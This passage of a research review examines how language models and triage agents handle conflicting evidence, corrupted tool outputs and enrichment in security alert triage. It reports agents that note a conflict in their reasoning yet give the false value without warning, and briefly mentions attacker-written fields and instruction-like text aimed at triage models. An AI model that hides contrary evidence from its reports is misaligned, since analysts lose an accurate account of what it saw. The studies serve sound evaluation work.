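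The experiments show that a simple internal change can shift a model between relying on memory and relying on supplied text, but not that the model has a setting for trusting one supplied record over another. On the scanner alert, pushing the model towards the input would probably increase the influence of both the inventory entry and the lease record, while pushing it towards memory would leave it with its general idea of how scanners behave.

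### When two supplied items disagree

Jin and colleagues also gave eight models retrieved passages that contained the correct answer, with and without misleading passages written by ChatGPT. They measured the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in each reply. Adding the misleading passages lowered this share from 72% to 61% for ChatGPT and from 63% to 46% for Llama 2 13B. Five of the eight models reproduced more of the false answer than of the correct one. On average, ChatGPT's replies contained 61% of the correct answer's words and 47% of the false answer's, so some replies must have included words from both.

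*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions whose wording fits more than one person or thing. For example, two documents may give different birth years for Michael Jordan because one is about the basketball player and the other is about a professor. Both are right, and a good answer reports both. The researchers also gave each question up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant or poor ones, which brought the average to 5.5 documents per question.

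The best standard system, built on Llama 3.3 70B, scored 32.6% on exact match. All the standard systems did worse as the number of documents supporting each answer became more uneven. Results improved when separate copies of the model each read one document and then debated the answer, but a large gap remained.

As with the two Michael Jordans, the inventory entry and the lease record in the scanner example may both be correct, each for a different time. A model that treats them as conflicting claims about the same thing may choose one on superficial grounds. It would do better to identify the time each record describes and compare it with the time of the alert.

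Sometimes the documents do not settle the question, and the model should say so. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes 128 such cases in its benchmark of 736. It scores refusals with F1, which penalises both unnecessary and missed refusals and reaches 1 when there are no errors. Four open models of up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 0.429 without special training. In triage, the equivalent response is "needs review", which is the right verdict on the scanner alert until someone calls the laptop's owner.

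Models do better when they only have to pick the more reliable source. In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 200 factual conflicts for which people had established the right choice. The model picked the right document 78.3% of the time, compared with 53.4% for random choice.

### What tips the choice

Repetition has the clearest effect. Xie and colleagues gave models different numbers of passages for and against their original answers. The table shows how often models kept those answers on one question set, again leaving aside "uncertain":

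| Model | 1 passage for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |

Jin and colleagues also found that models tend to favour the answer that appears more often. In a SOC, the scanner label could reach the model through the inventory, an alert tag, an old ticket and an earlier agent's summary, all based on one entry, while the lease appears only once. A model that goes by the number of records would favour the scanner label, even though the extra copies add no evidence. Xie and colleagues used separately written passages, so they did not test whether copies of a single sentence have the same effect.

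Models also favour evidence that agrees with what they would have answered anyway. In the same experiment, ChatGPT kept its answer 43.0% of the time with one passage on each side and 63.3% with two on each side, although the passages were evenly split both times. For the scanner, the closest equivalent to a prior answer is the model's general idea of what such activity means. If its first guess is "routine scan", the inventory entry supports that guess, whereas a model that first suspects an intruder may give the lease record more weight.

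The order of the passages affects models differently. PaLM 2 kept its original answer in 38.6% of cases when the supporting passage came first, and in 72.2% when the opposing passage came first. Llama 2 7B did so in 33.3% and 82.8% of cases, so both models favoured what they read last. ChatGPT slightly favoured what it read first, and GPT-4 changed by less than two percentage points. Checking the inventory first and the lease last would therefore help some models and hurt others. A security team can find out which position its own model favours by running the same alert with the records in both orders.

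Irrelevant material can make a model less likely to use relevant records, whether those records are true or false. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage for each rival answer, plus unrelated passages. When they raised the number of unrelated passages from one to three, the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B drew its answer from an unrelated passage rose from 2.6% to 13.1%, while ChatGPT hardly changed. Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the one that contained the answer. GPT-4o's override rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, but Claude Opus also followed correct documents less often, in 77.8% of cases, down from 90.1%. Hundreds of connection records in the scanner alert might therefore make a model less likely to rely on the stale inventory entry, but they might equally make it miss the lease record that corrects the entry.

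Those experiments compared relevant material with irrelevant material. They did not compare two relevant records that differ in how directly they answer the question, a difference that may matter more in triage. "Authorised vulnerability scanner" comes close to answering whether the activity is harmless. The lease record shows only who holds the address, and the model has to work out why that matters.

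### Dates, authority and rows of log fields

The experiments above did not isolate the effect of a stated date. In ConflictRAG, Wang and colleagues had a model score documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. A formula then ranked the documents and picked the right one 82.7% of the time, about four percentage points more often than a model asked to choose directly. The formula gave authority and recency the largest weights, but it sets each weight by how much scores differ between documents, without checking which document is correct. The study shows that a ranking procedure can use dates and authority, but it does not test whether a model notices them without the procedure.

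In the scanner example, a model would have to connect "last confirmed 14 months ago" with the start of the lease. Preferring the newest record is not always right. If the alert fired on Monday and a new lease began on Tuesday, the new lease identifies the wrong device.

It is equally uncertain whether models give more weight to sources that appear authoritative. One of the false passages in Xie and colleagues' study stated that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited an official French government website. The passages were persuasive overall, but the researchers did not compare versions with and without such appeals to authority. A model might trust an "official asset inventory" over an unlabelled DHCP record, but the experiments here do not establish that it does, or how large the effect would be.

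Most of these experiments used prose, but in triage a model often has to choose between a readable sentence and a row of log fields. Pham Van and Tran's models followed false facts from a knowledge graph, so structured data can mislead a model too, but the study did not test a structured record against a sentence that contradicted it. Lou and colleagues found that their internal direction worked with both a one-line false statement and a longer, more fluent one, but both were prose.

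Whether an inventory entry such as "this address belongs to an authorised vulnerability scanner" outweighs a lease row containing a timestamp, an address, a hardware identifier and a device name is therefore untested in alert triage. It may, because the sentence states a conclusion that the model would have to infer from the row. A simple comparison would therefore mix the effect of the record's format with the effect of the reasoning it requires. A fair test would present the same facts in both formats, with the inventory entry sometimes a row and the lease sometimes a sentence, and would also vary their order. Until someone runs that test on a triage model, the effect of repetition and position on log evidence is also an inference from question-answering experiments.

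## Agents that adopt false results from their tools

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the text they gave the model. A triage agent writes its own queries, and its software inserts each result as the reply. On the scanner alert, the agent looks up the address and gets back "authorised vulnerability scanner", and its next query may assume that this is true. Unlike a model given a fixed passage, the agent can also query a second system.

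Four studies from 2026 tested how agents handle the results of their own tool calls. None used security alerts, so applying their findings to triage is an inference.

### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that does a delegated task and reports back) and a code executor (which runs programs the agent writes). For each tool, they took a genuine result and changed only the part relevant to the answer.

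The search test used 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results so that a false answer fit the surrounding text. In some runs the false answer was a plausible one, a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz in place of the current one. In other runs it was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, or an invented name or absurd number.

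In the sub-agent test, the agent had to summarise three named documents from a set of 45 papers and novels. The sub-agent returned five sentences on each, without the source text. The researchers replaced one main claim with a false one or, in a second version, kept the true claims and added a false one. The code test used 300 arithmetic problems. The agent's program ran correctly, but the researchers' software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. On half the problems, it also reversed the sign. A harsher version used factors from about 2 to 101.

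The adoption rate is the number of runs whose final answer used the false content, divided by the number in which that content reached the agent. The override rate covers only items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption, plausible false result | Override, plausible false result | Adoption, other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (answer to another question), 36.9% (invented or absurd value) |
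| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (false claim added) |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger numerical error) |

Adoption rates varied widely between models. In search, they ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, adopted 4.9% of the false numbers, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%, even though it solved 93.6% of the problems on its own. Models were more likely to adopt errors that looked normal. They adopted the false number in 56.3% of runs when it had the correct sign, compared with 14.7% when the sign was reversed.

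The search figures require caution because the agents could not have found the truth by searching again. The researchers' software altered the results of every search in the same way and removed any that still contained the correct answer, so the model's memory was the only evidence against the false answer. Adoption was highest, at 76.6%, on questions whose answers change quickly, where preferring the web to memory is often sensible, but it was still 59.7% on questions whose answers never change. Without help, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named the monkey Albert II after reading altered results.

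Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the search questions. The models adopted the false answer in 48.9% to 59.3% of the runs where they encountered it, and their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%. These estimates are rough because each model had only one run per question. For example, Sonnet 5's override rate of 33.3% has a 95% interval from 13.6% to 54.5%.

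### Harder tasks and other ways of delivering the result

The highest adoption rate came from a test on long documents. Seven models answered 60 multiple-choice questions about texts they never saw. A sub-agent supplied a report of eight to ten sentences on each text, and the researchers changed the one sentence that decided the answer. The models chose the false option in 94.7% of cases, while with an accurate report they were right 99.2% of the time. The override rate, the share of correct answers that the false report displaced, was 91.9%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models were right only 40.3% of the time without a report, on questions with four options. The result mainly shows how completely an agent's answer depends on a delegated summary when the agent cannot check the source.

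Agents adopted false results 58.9% of the time on questions that took several linked searches and 21.5% of the time on arithmetic word problems. On tasks that needed both a fact and a calculation, accuracy fell from more than 98% to between 19.8% and 26.2% when both tools returned false results.

With six of the models, the researchers tested whether it matters that the false content arrives as a tool result. They put the same kind of content in the user's message or under a heading that marked it as context.

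| Source of the false content | As a tool result | In the user's message | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Delivering false retrieved facts and summaries through a tool made little difference to how often models adopted them, though adoption of false search results was somewhat higher when they appeared under a context heading instead. This is some evidence that the findings of question-answering experiments on supplied passages carry over to agents that search. In calculation tasks, however, a model that received a wrong number in the prompt almost always gave its own answer, but often accepted the same kind of error from a program it had just written. The instructions may explain part of this gap, since the prompt for the tool condition told the model to use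 the tool to solve the problem.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Agents often behaved as if something was wrong. Nearly all the models called the code executor more often when its output was false than when it was correct. Yang and colleagues then took only the runs that ended with the false value and read the reasoning that six models had produced just before their final answers.

For Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode, the text mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of these runs with the code executor and contained the correct value in 64.2%. For the 30B version, the figures were 87.9% and 73.0%. When a model mentions a conflict, it notes that the printed number looks wrong and sometimes gives the right one, but still reports the printed number. The 235B model warned the user in 12 of 173 runs, and the 30B model in none of 355. With search, the two models mentioned a conflict less often,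 in 59.3% and 49.9% of runs.

Across all 14 models and both tools, 4.2% of the answers that contained false content included a warning. Muse Glimmer 30B gave most of these warnings, because it warned in about half of its search cases. Without it, the rate was 1.5%.

These percentages exclude runs in which a doubt led the model to reject the false value, so they may understate how much doubting helps. The "conflict" label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting. GPT-5.4 mini and nano mentioned conflicts in only 4.1% to 14.6% of runs, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which can omit doubts.

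A separate test supports the idea that the models' internal states contain information about whether a tool result is false, even when the models accept it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three open models, recorded just after the first result from the code executor. It separated runs in which the model accepted a correct number from runs in which it accepted a false one, with scores of 0.993 to 1.000, where 1 is perfect. Asking the models to check conflicting results, or labelling results as unreliable, reduced adoption of false results only modestly.

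In the scanner alert, the equivalent failure would be for the agent to mention the laptop's lease in its reasoning log but describe a routine scan in its closing note. An analyst who read only the note would not learn that the agent had seen the contrary evidence.

### When a bad tool is worse than none

Adoption rates measure how often an agent repeats a false result, but not whether it would have done better without the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by varying only whether tool calls returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. The prompt, available actions and number of steps stayed the same. In the main misleading condition, each search returned paragraphs from pages other than the one the agent had asked for.

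| Task | Model | Faithful evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several pages (word overlap with the right answer, 0 to 100) | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same questions | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims (% correct) | Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Word problems with a calculator (% correct) | Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

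In every row, the agent scored lower with persistently misleading evidence than with no evidence. The researchers also replaced the unrelated paragraphs with plausible ones about people or things connected to the question. Qwen2.5 7B then scored 9.5, still less than half its score with no evidence.

Some of the near-zero scores come from agents that ran out of steps, not from agents that believed something false. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps in the misleading condition, so it was often still searching when it reached the limit. A triage agent that runs out of steps could at least pass the alert to an analyst. The calculator test comes closer to measuring adoption, because the tool returned a definite wrong number, off by about 10% for whole numbers.

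Agents recovered when later searches returned faithful evidence. Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.1 when only its first search was misleading, not far below the 44.8 it reached with faithful evidence throughout. An old inventory entry may therefore do limited harm to an agent that then looks up the lease. Hedging did not protect the agents here either, and runs in which Qwen2.5 7B hedged more in its first step were more likely to fail.

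Discarding suspicious results was only a partial remedy. The software fetched each result twice and rejected it if the two versions shared too little text. With 70% of the results corrupted, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.8. Once a result is rejected, the agent has only its own knowledge, so the remedy works only if that knowledge is good. A triage agent that rejects a record about its own network therefore needs to check another record or ask a person. Fetching twice would also fail to catch the scanner's inventory entry, since an outdated database returns the same wrong entry each time.

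Most of the models in this study were small, all date from 2024, and GPT-4o was the only commercial one. The calculator test covered only 100 problems.

### The right value in a file the agent did not read

An agent can also lose a correct result from one of its tools. Many agent systems save a long tool output to a file, and the agent opens the parts it wants. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, by Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), tested the effect of this on 158 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. The agents had to run a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input. They received its report either in full in their input, up to 100,000 characters, or as a table of contents with a file to open.

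The simulator could also write chosen quantities to a second file, with more digits and in a layout the agent specified. When the report came as a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs, and mostly answered from the second file instead. In one run, the report gave an acidity of 2.751, which was the correct option. The agent read 2.75065 in the second file, truncated it to 2.750 and chose that.

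Because the simulator is deterministic, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find where each answer went wrong. GPT-5.2 computed the right value at nearly the same rate with the report in view (65.0% of runs) as with the table of contents (62.5%). When it had seen the right value, however, it answered correctly in 95.3% of runs with the report in view and only 82.4% with the table of contents. In a stricter test, the researchers froze GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one with and without the report in view. Accuracy was 71.2% with it and 61.8% without it.

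Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. When told that the report was the authoritative file, they nearly always read it, and they then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about one run in ten and almost never cut off digits.

The loss in accuracy depended on an unusual feature of the questions, whose options differed in the last digit. Agents' habit of answering from extracts they made themselves is more relevant to triage. An agent might save thousands of connection records to a file, query it for destinations and counts, and base its verdict on the results. If the query left out the column showing which device held the address, the agent would leave that evidence unread in the file. A reviewer could detect this by checking which files the agent opened, but not from the verdict alone.

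### Do stronger models rely on tools more or less?

Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted false results less often. Four pairs of models from the same family show the pattern (adoption of plausible false results, smaller model first):

| Models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12B and 31B | 78.9%, 66.0% | 61.4%, 22.5% | 21.0%, 20.4% |
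| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 81.9%, 75.7% | 42.2%, 38.6% | 52.2%, 37.9% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 81.4%, 77.2% | 54.9%, 28.6% | 54.6%, 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, nano and mini | 83.4%, 72.0% | 40.5%, 23.9% | 60.4%, 48.8% |

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Their agents sorted research papers into 40 subjects from the title and abstract. One tool was a graph neural network, a model that learns from links between items, here citations between papers. The agent's answer matched the network's about 60% of the time for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 97% for the 3B version and 98% for the 7B version. The tool also gave a separate score indicating when its label was likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, the 7B agent made a single call, read the label and did not check the score.

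Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Wang and Vemuri did not falsify any tool results, so agreement counts correct labels as well as wrong ones. The network was right on 30% to 71% of papers, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of the papers it was linked to, while the 7B model without tools was right on 16% to 42%. It is reasonable to follow a tool that is usually more accurate than one's own guess. When the 1.5B model departed from the network's label, its answers mostly got worse, so part of the increase in agreement with model size comes from the larger models reporting the label more faithfully. The prompt also told the agents to consult their tools before answering.

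Wang and Vemuri argue that stronger agents lose more by deferring because they leave better alternatives unused. At 7B, an agent that could look up the subjects of linked papers was right 81% of the time where those subjects mostly matched, compared with 71% for the network. But the agent that deferred to the network was a separate one that couldn't look up those subjects, so its failure to use them is not evidence of poor judgement.

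Wang and Vemuri also used smaller models, with at most 7 billion parameters, while the open models in the table above start at 12 billion. Two other 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and OLMo 2, agreed with the network on only 53% and 60% of papers, so near-total deference may be partly a trait of the Qwen family.

Yang and colleagues' data support the explanation by task. Their models adopted false claims about well-known older papers in 24.0% of cases and about papers published after their training in 55.4%, which suggests that models defer more when they know less. Lack of knowledge does not explain everything, though, since GPT-5.4 nano accepted false results for arithmetic that it could do correctly itself. A direct test would be to falsify the network's labels on papers that each model classifies correctly unaided, using models of different sizes. Neither study included this test.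 For a SOC, a larger model is probably somewhat safer, but even the four commercial models in the 90-question test adopted about half of the false answers they received.

### Matching the tools to steps in triage

The tools in these experiments resemble steps that a triage agent carries out. The match below is an inference from how the tools work, and none of the four studies tested it:

| Tool in the experiments | Closest step in triage | Error that could pass unnoticed |
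|---|---|---|
| Web search | Looking up an address's reputation or a machine's owner | A label that was once correct and fits the activity |
| Sub-agent | Having a second agent summarise log records | A summary with one wrong statement and no records attached |
| Code executor | Running a script that computes a risk score | A wrong score within the normal range |

The percentages are not a reliable estimate for triage, even though the situations are similar. Models could adopt false results more often in triage, because they usually have no remembered answer to compare with a false record. They could also do so less often, because a triage agent can often check a second system that holds the true record, and the altered searches prevented such a check.

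The sub-agent case is the closest match. A triage agent that asks another model whether a machine's logs show anything unusual, and gets back a paragraph, is in much the same position as the agents that answered questions about documents they had never seen. But the triage agent can usually request the log rows behind the paragraph.

For risk scores, the graph neural network is often a better comparison than the code executor, because a model can redo a sum but cannot recompute a score from a vendor's detection system whose workings it does not know. It can only look for separate signs that the score is wrong, and the 7B agent in Wang and Vemuri's study rarely checked the sign it had. The arithmetic results suggest that a model would probably notice a risk score of minus 40 but miss a score of 12 on a machine that should have 87, since 12 looks like any other low score.

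## What experiments on alert triage have measured

Three studies from 2026 gave models security alerts, unlike the experiments above, in which agents answered factual questions, did sums and sorted research papers. The studies measured how often models close alerts about real attacks, how much access to the logs helps, and whether enrichment about people and devices improves verdicts. None gave a model false enrichment, so the closest evidence on how models handle it comes from experiments on code review.

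### Five agent designs on the same alerts

ALERT-BENCH, the test set of 1,247 alerts described earlier, requires an agent to find its own evidence. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the recording through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM system, and labelled each resulting alert by matching it to the attack events marked in the recording. An agent receives one alert without its label, investigates, and either escalates or closes it. It can search for related alerts, search events for an address or username, count alerts, look for unusual patterns, and look up which machine an identifier refers to. The machine lookup is the only enrichment in the benchmark.

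The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent, all running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

| Design | How it works | Limit on tool calls | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 5 in each run | 54.2% |
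| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own decision | 7 | about 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 | 70.2% |

The ReAct and Self-Refine figures were calculated from other totals in the paper. Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, used the fewest tokens and missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens and missed the most attacks, largely because its self-review overturned correct decisions. Self-Consistency sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts but missed more than half of the attack alerts. A SOC that tracked only its analysts' workload would rate this design the best.

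Most of the missed attacks were detectable. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five designs, and none escalated the other 26. Three attack alerts came from log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number, so an agent could not have recognised them as attacks from the line alone.

### When a search finds nothing

Agents usually closed an attack alert if their searches returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts in that situation, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. The other four designs, including ReAct, each closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing. Of the 602 misses across the five designs, 211 followed investigations that retrieved no records.

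The gap between ReAct and Direct-Prompt comes from the alerts for which searches found no records. The published rates imply that each design missed about 47 attack alerts after finding records, but that after finding none, ReAct missed about 69 and Direct-Prompt about 44. ReAct was allowed more searches but ended up without records more often. With each failed search, it also seemed to become more confident that an alert was harmless, since it escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned records and 11.9% after two searches returned nothing.

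In ALERT-BENCH, finding no records was almost worthless as evidence that an alert was harmless. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 wrong ones (81.6% correct). Harmless alerts make up 82.0% of the test set, so an agent closing alerts at random would have been right about as often. Closing alerts when no records turn up looks sensible in a SOC because most alerts are harmless, but every wrong closure is a missed attack.

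The study observed this pattern but did not test it experimentally, for example by hiding records from some agents. Alerts whose searches return nothing may also be harder in other ways. On harmless alerts, however, the closure rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points with and without records, so the agents were already inclined to close alerts and needed a record to decide otherwise.

An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. Even with the right time window, the activity may be logged under a machine's name instead of its address. In one run on a second recording, an attacker tried many web paths, and the agent searched for one that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, and the agent wrongly closed the alert. Searching for the attacker's address would probably have revealed the other requests.

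A failed lookup supports even less than an empty one, because the search never took place. In the scanner example, the agent's search for the lease record could end in several ways:

| Outcome | What happened | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Failed lookup | The log server timed out or rejected the query | Nothing about who holds the address |
| Empty result | The query ran, but no lease record matched the address and time window | Little, since the server may have granted the lease before the window began |
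| Clean result | A record shows that the scanner held the address when the alert fired | The inventory entry is correct on this point |

None of the three outcomes contradicts the inventory entry, but only the last confirms it. If the agent's software turns an error into a blank field, the model cannot distinguish a failed lookup from one that found nothing. ALERT-BENCH preserves the difference by recording the error message when the server rejects a query. Enrichment results need the same distinction, because "No reputation record found" may mean that the feed is late, as in the MOVEit case, or that its server was down.

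The agents also retrieved less evidence before closing alerts than before escalating them. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation, while Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Part of this difference arises because empty searches lead to closures. Still, a cautious design would gather more evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it, because only a closure ends the investigation.

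Of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 220 came from someone scanning a web server for hidden directories or weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Two detection rules produced all 220 and fired on nothing harmless, so always escalating alerts from those rules would have beaten every agent. Some SOCs also treat scans from the internet as background noise and might not count closing every such alert as a mistake. The researchers ran each design once on each alert, using a single model that is now well behind the best available. The miss rates therefore reflect how these agents handled web scans with little local context, and they are a poor estimate of how often triage agents miss attacks in general. The agents' response to empty searches is the more useful finding, because it doesn't obviously depend on the type of attack.

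### A summary compared with the logs

Eilertsen's study, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, shows the benefit of retrieving records more clearly. It compared models given only a summary with the same models after they had queried the logs. The researchers took two half-hour periods of logs from one web server, one during an attack that included password guessing and one with no attack. They attached the same invented alert to both, with only the text "Suspicious behaviour".

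In the summary condition, the model received the alert and an overview of the network monitoring logs, with event counts and the most active addresses. In the other condition, the model also went through the workflow described earlier, choosing up to four prepared queries. It could write one query of its own, search the text logs for keywords and request one more round before giving a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. Each of four models ran 100 times per condition.

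| Model | Attack called malicious (summary, then with logs) | Attack called benign (summary, then with logs) | Harmless case called benign, with logs | Harmless case left uncertain, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0%, 94% | 1%, 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0%, 81% | 100%, 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0%, 95% | 35%, 3% | 85% | 14% |

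With only a summary, no model called the attack malicious in any run. With the logs, they did so in 93% of runs on average. The paper reports that the models given only the summary classified the attack as benign, but its figures support this only for Gemma, which called everything benign. The other three mostly answered "uncertain", which was reasonable because the summary covered only network monitoring, and a decisive sign of the attack, 286 failed logins for one account, was in a different log.

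The distinction matters in triage because an uncertain alert goes to an analyst. If only "benign" verdicts count as missed attacks, the average miss rate fell from 34% with the summary to just under 2% with the logs. GPT-5 mini missed no attacks in either condition, so the logs made its escalations more informative without making it safer.

GPT-5 mini also answered "uncertain" in every run on the harmless case, even though it requested a second round of evidence in 98% of those runs. As a filter, it would have saved the analysts no work. The prompt told all the models to use "malicious" or "benign" only when highly confident, and GPT-5 mini evidently applied this more strictly than the others. Only two of the 400 runs on the harmless case ended in a "malicious" verdict. Eilertsen argues that this caution is preferable to closing alerts about real attacks.

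The 100 runs repeated the same two cases, so they measure each model's consistency, not how it would handle different attacks. The logs come from an earlier version of the dataset family behind ALERT-BENCH, so the two studies are less independent than they appear. The summary omitted information that the logs contained, so the experiment shows the effect of withholding evidence from a model, whereas in the scanner example the model has the evidence and discounts it.

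### Attacks that disappear after detection

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) showed models the evidence directly, and they still dismissed attacks. The study simulates a large technology company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. By default, the company has 200 employees and 343 devices, and its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

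Ordinary software detects suspicious signals and groups those about the same person or device into alerts. For each alert, the model reads up to 25 of the underlying events and some data from identity tables, including a person's role, team, usual working hours and on-call status, or whether the inventory lists a device. If the model answers "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes.

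Canale counted attack cases as well as alerts, because one attack can raise several alerts. A case counts as lost if the model closed every alert about it, since analysts can still see the attack while any of its alerts stays open. In the main test, which scored a day and a half of activity, the detection software found 39 of 73 attack cases.

| Set-up | False positives per day | Detected attack cases lost | Share of all 73 cases still visible |
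|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software, no model | 32.7 | none | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 37% |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that makes its own queries | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) | 41% |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also removed between a third and nearly half of the detected attacks. A SOC that watched only its alert queue would see a large improvement without noticing the lost attacks. Letting Gemini 4 make its own queries preserved more attacks but left almost three times as many false positives.

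The models mostly read real events and judged them harmless, so invented evidence does not explain the losses. Neither model cited an event that was missing from its input, and on real attacks 56% to 68% of the events they cited belonged to the attack. A repeat run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts that the model saw, including those from the warm-up period that Canale did not score.

Canale then removed the identity tables from flash-lite's input. Its recall, the share of all 73 attack cases still visible to analysts, fell from 0.30 to 0.21, a loss of about seven cases, while the number of false positives stayed the same. Enrichment therefore helped this model recognise attacks, probably because the tables supplied context missing from the event records, such as whether an engineer who used emergency access at 3 a.m. was on call. Canale also found that without the device inventory,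 the detection software raised 64% more false positives because it could no longer connect a person's account with their laptop.

The simulator's tables were always correct, so the experiment compared accurate enrichment with none. It also covered only one model and one simulated period. An outdated on-call list might do more harm than a missing one, since it could make an intruder's emergency access look routine, but the experiment did not test this.

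Canale also found that plausible explanations in fields an attacker can write to increased the number of alerts wrongly closed, while text that looked like instructions to the model rarely did.

The percentages of lost cases come from only 39 attacks, so a difference of five cases between two models could easily be chance. But Flash-lite's tendency to close attacks recurred in three other simulated periods, where it closed 45.2% of 186 attack alerts. The simulated company faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real organisation of 200 people would. Canale describes the set-up as favourable because every log source and identity table is present unless an experiment removes it. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detection software found almost no attacks within a realistic number of alerts, so the study could not meaningfully test the model's verdicts there.

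### Changing the context and nothing else

To measure misplaced trust in enrichment, an experiment has to keep an alert's logs the same and change only the enrichment, from correct to missing to false. None of these three studies does this. ALERT-BENCH provides almost no enrichment, Eilertsen varied access to the logs, and Canale's tables were either correct or absent. No such experiment on security alerts appears to have been published, although one may exist. Phishing research has a related gap. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) tested two models on emails with and without details of the sender, links and attachments. Like Canale's test without identity tables, it shows what extra fields contribute, but not what happens when a field is false.

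Research on code review has come much closer to isolating the effect of context. A model decides whether a piece of code contains a security flaw, and the researchers vary what accompanies the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on code in three programming languages and measured how far the verdicts shifted between a reassuring and an alarming context. The average shift was 33.2% when they changed the wording of the task, 23.5% when they changed the result of an earlier analysis from safe to vulnerable, and 18.4% when they changed the author from a senior security engineer to a new junior developer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) likewise varied only the framing of a code change, presenting it as either bug-free or containing a bug, and found a systematic bias.

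The earlier analysis result most closely matches SOC enrichment, since it resembles an EDR status of "mitigated" or a previous agent's verdict. Shahriar and colleagues found that such context mostly changed how willing a model was to report a flaw and hardly improved its ability to find one. Alarming context raised correct detections and false alarms by nearly the same amount, and models often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw. They limited each explanation to ten words, which may have discouraged careful reasoning.

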